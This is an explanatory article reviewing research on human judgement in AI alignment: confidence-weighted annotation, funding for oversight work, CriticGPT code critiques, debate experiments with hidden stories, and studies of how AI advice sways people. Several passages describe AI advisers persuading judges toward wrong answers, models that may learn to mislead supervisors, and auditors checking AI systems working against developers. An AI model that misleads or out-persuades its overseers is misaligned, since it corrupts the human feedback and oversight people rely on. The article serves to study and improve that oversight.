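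Another of its proposals is to give more weight to confident annotators. Suppose one annotator is 90% sure that answer A is better, and two others are each 60% sure that it is B. A majority vote picks B. If the three judge independently and their confidence is accurate, and neither answer had a head start, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A is better with a probability of 80%. But if the first annotator is right only 60% of the time when she claims to be 90% sure, the probability falls to 40% and the majority was the better guide. UK AISI therefore also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

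UK AISI's agenda also covers people who check the actions of AI systems that may be working against their developers. Almost everything these auditors see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare exception. UK AISI asks for trials of ways to keep auditors attentive, and of AI tools that might help them.

### Who pays

The largest fund is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. The total reached £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants. The fund covers cognitive science, among other fields, but AISI did not break the total down by field in the announcement. The three projects it described there concern the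 design of a safer AI system, the economics of incentives and the mathematics of training, not how people judge.

UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026. It later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

Some American grants focus more directly on human judgement. The National Science Foundation is giving the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 from 2025 to 2028 for *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. The project addresses the strong assumptions that RLHF makes about what a preference means, which is also the problem behind the comparison of reward and regret. The foundation is also giving a computer scientist and a cognitive scientist $900,000 over four years to study how people and AI make decisions together,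 according to UC Irvine's *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025).

Private funders support related work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, awarded $1.5 million to two researchers who study when models learn to mislead their human supervisors, according to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems*. Experiments can cost much less. *human ai complementarity for identifying harm*, by Rishub, describes a project on how people and AI can identify harm together. The project's first stage cost $18,000, 90% of which went on experiments with people recruited through Prolific.

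In their open letter *The missing discipline in AI*, Sacher, Michie and colleagues (2026) write mainly about what AI does to its users, such as making them over-reliant or anxious. They ask developers to test for such effects before release and over repeated use, and researchers to agree on common measures. They also call for joint training across disciplines, and for behavioural scientists to take part from the design stage onwards, including in decisions about fine-tuning. They want funders to set money aside for behavioural research, which they think otherwise loses out to technical tests. None of their five recommendations deals with how developers collect judgements from annotators.

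## Can people judge answers that they could not check alone?

Annotators now have to judge long programs, mathematical proofs and expert advice that many of them could not have produced. Giving them more time doesn't always solve the problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code and look things up, but they found far fewer bugs than models did.

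Researchers have tried two kinds of help. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer to the annotator. In debate, which Irving and Askell wanted psychologists to study, two sides defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Both methods assume that checking a claim about an error is easier than finding the error. For example, a reviewer may not notice that a program lets users open files outside a permitted folder, but she can confirm it quickly once someone points to the line and explains how it works.

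Help can also mislead her. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A critic finds the bug in 16 of them, but also invents bugs in 20 of the 80 sound programs. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| How the reviewer decides | Faulty programs accepted | Sound programs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the critic | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Believes everything the critic claims | 4 | 20 | 24 |
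| Checks the claims and dismisses 15 of the 20 invented bugs | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The same critic can cut a reviewer's errors by almost half or increase them by half, depending on whether the reviewer can tell real bugs from invented ones.

### A model that reviews code

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, at OpenAI from a GPT-4 model. The training had four main steps.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as though they had found it in a review.
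2. A model wrote several critiques of each altered program, quoting passages of code and commenting on what was wrong with them.
3. The contractors rated the critiques. They recorded whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic on its scores.

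Inserting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Without a known bug, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also make more false claims. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

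reward model score + b × number of passages criticised

where b sets how much a longer list counts. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. If b is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If b is 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for programs containing ChatGPT's own errors. Reviewers who were given a CriticGPT critique to edit wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided people. The reviewers with CriticGPT's help often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was probably to filter out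 bad claims.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference doesn't measure how much the critiques improved people's judgement. CriticGPT criticised only some of the answers, which probably contained more errors than the rest, and some reviewers may have believed false critiques.

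These results date from 2024 and come mostly from short pieces of code. The researchers did not test bugs spread across many lines or files, which are harder to point to and explain.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. General knowledge was little help with fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

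Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns replying. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. In each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, and could also ask questions. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

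For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, which kept the amount of text per round equal in both formats. The 19 people who argued and judged included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions but had the model GPT-4 Turbo write the arguments. It wrote 16 versions of each, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. The researchers selected 21 paid judges from 30 candidates for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

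| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time in the GPT-4 Turbo study, although they answered a different set of questions.

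The evidence from human debaters is fairly weak. It comes from 154 debates and 96 sessions with a single adviser, and the ten-point difference is only just statistically significant. The researchers also started the adviser sessions four months after they began collecting debates, so the participants and their experience differed between the two conditions. The result for GPT-4 Turbo is stronger, but it comes from only 21 judges and 47 questions.

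GPT-4 probably did well as a single adviser because its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. This suggests that a single adviser becomes more dangerous as it becomes more skilful.

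Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as judges. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate when judging debates between weaker models than debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a deliberately harsh comparison. If a chatbot is right on 95% of questions, someone who accepts every answer will be right more often than the judges in either study. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when its training may have rewarded it for misleading people.

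Single advisers also left judges too confident. Michael and colleagues scored each judgement as

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Leaving aside the cost of continuing, a judge who is 95% sure loses 0.07 points if she is right and 4.3 if she is wrong. If she gives even odds and stops immediately, she loses exactly 1 point. Judges lost an average of 0.89 points in debates between people, but 1.24 with a human adviser. With the adviser, they would have scored better by admitting at the start that they didn't know.

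### What a hidden story can't test

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters more information than she has, but she may reason as well as they do, and she can understand the decisive passage as soon as someone shows it to her. An annotator checking a difficult proof can already see every line, so quoting one to her wouldn't help. She can't tell which step fails, and she may not understand either the objection or the reply.

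A short story also contains much less evidence than the research literature behind a scientific question. Michael and colleagues add that they did not test judges who start with strong opinions or include questions about politics and ethics. Khan and colleagues point out that their models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, so a model that deliberately deceives people might argue differently.

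Debate doesn't always help, even with reading questions. Two 2022 studies by Parrish and others, which Khan and colleagues cite, found no benefit from debates of one or two turns.

### When help only adds persuasion

Reasoning questions are more like the problem of the difficult proof, because the person already has the information she needs but may reason badly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how a single AI adviser influences people on questions about physics, probability, logic and facts.

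In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed these five with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. On the first four, the model defended either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. On average, students were 95% sure of their original answer to this fifth question. The table shows how many gave it up after the conversation.

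| | Model was right four times | Model was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who didn't see the correct answers were no less likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times in a row (chance could explain the difference between 38% and 48%). Seeing the answers helped students distrust a bad adviser, but it also made them likely to trust a good one too much. Two-thirds of the students who had watched the model get everything right then followed its wrong advice.

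Other students saw only a line that named an answer as correct, with no argument. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The model was defending the wrong answer, so the more persuasive conversation made people less accurate.

Prior knowledge gives people some protection against false claims. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question that the student had answered confidently. When the model disagreed with the student, it persuaded her 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones. This is a problem for assisted annotation, because annotators need the most help where they are least sure.

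Advice can mislead people even without an argument. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 students to decide whether simulated tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. About half the students also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, which were all of one type. On those ten, these students made an average of 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for students without recommendations. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the recommendations kept making the same errors after the recommendations stopped.

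Most students who received recommendations still classified most of the ten samples correctly. But the task only required them to compare two colours, so their extra errors show that people may follow advice even when they could easily check it.

Biased advice can also change how people answer later questions, even before they see the advice on those questions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. People chose "sadder" 53% of the time, although it was right for only half the groups. A model trained on their answers chose "sadder" for 65% of new groups.

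Another 50 people then answered each item, saw this model's answer and could change their own. Before they worked with the model, they chose "sadder" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "sadder" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the final block. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

The same loop could arise in annotation if a developer trains an assistant on annotators' labels and then gives it to the annotators. The effect might be smaller, because annotators can reread a text, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants couldn't look again at the faces they had judged. The loop also depends on the model being biased. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate model improved people's judgements.

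AI recommendations may sway professional reviewers too. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, studied ten licensed therapists who checked notes from patients' first appointments against 13 criteria. Their employer then added pass-or-fail recommendations from Claude Sonnet 4. Average review time fell from 8.8 to 8.1 minutes, and the average pass rate rose by about two percentage points. But individual therapists' pass rates moved by as much as 35 points in either direction. The large changes occurred mainly where a therapist agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

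Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If an auditor agrees with the model on 95% of notes, their two pass rates can differ by at most five points. An auditor whose pass rate used to be 20 points higher than the model's must have lowered it by at least 15, if the notes are otherwise similar. The pattern suggests that auditors moved towards the model, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong to do so, because the study had no independent set of correct answers. The model may have found mentions of past trauma that auditors used to miss. The auditors also reviewed different notes before and after the change.

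### Which designs help?

The best evidence from human judges favours giving the judge two advisers who argue against each other. In both debate studies, judges with one adviser most often erred because they couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence. An opponent has a reason to reveal it. When judges got debates wrong, the side defending the right answer had often chosen its quotations badly. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round.

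Checkable quotations also seem to matter, although Khan and colleagues tested this only with language models as judges. Those judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations. A genuine quotation can still mislead out of context, which is another reason to have an opposing debater. In a code review, a test that makes the program fail could provide the same kind of checkable evidence.

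Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates between models. Judges also didn't need to see the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues stopped giving judges feedback after their initial training, and judges were still more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did need feedback to learn that their adviser was unreliable, but they had no opposing adviser or verified quotations to help them.

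Asking annotators to judge each item before they see advice doesn't stop bias from building up over many items, as the experiment with faces showed, but it does record the annotators' own answers, so the developer can see any drift. The developer could also give no advice on a random share of items, and give wrong advice on some items with known answers to see who follows it.

Judges' confidence can help decide which answers need more checking. Khan and colleagues tested this on debates between models in which judges could not ask questions. When they discarded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the judgements remained, and 94% of those were correct. A developer could send the items with discarded judgements to experts.

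Help that makes each annotator more accurate can make a group less accurate. Suppose five annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they all follow the same critic, which is right 90% of the time, each annotator improves by ten points, but the majority vote falls to 90% because everyone makes the same mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot improves when trained on labels from assisted annotators. They also recognise that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Giving annotators different critics, or giving some of them none, would keep their errors more independent.
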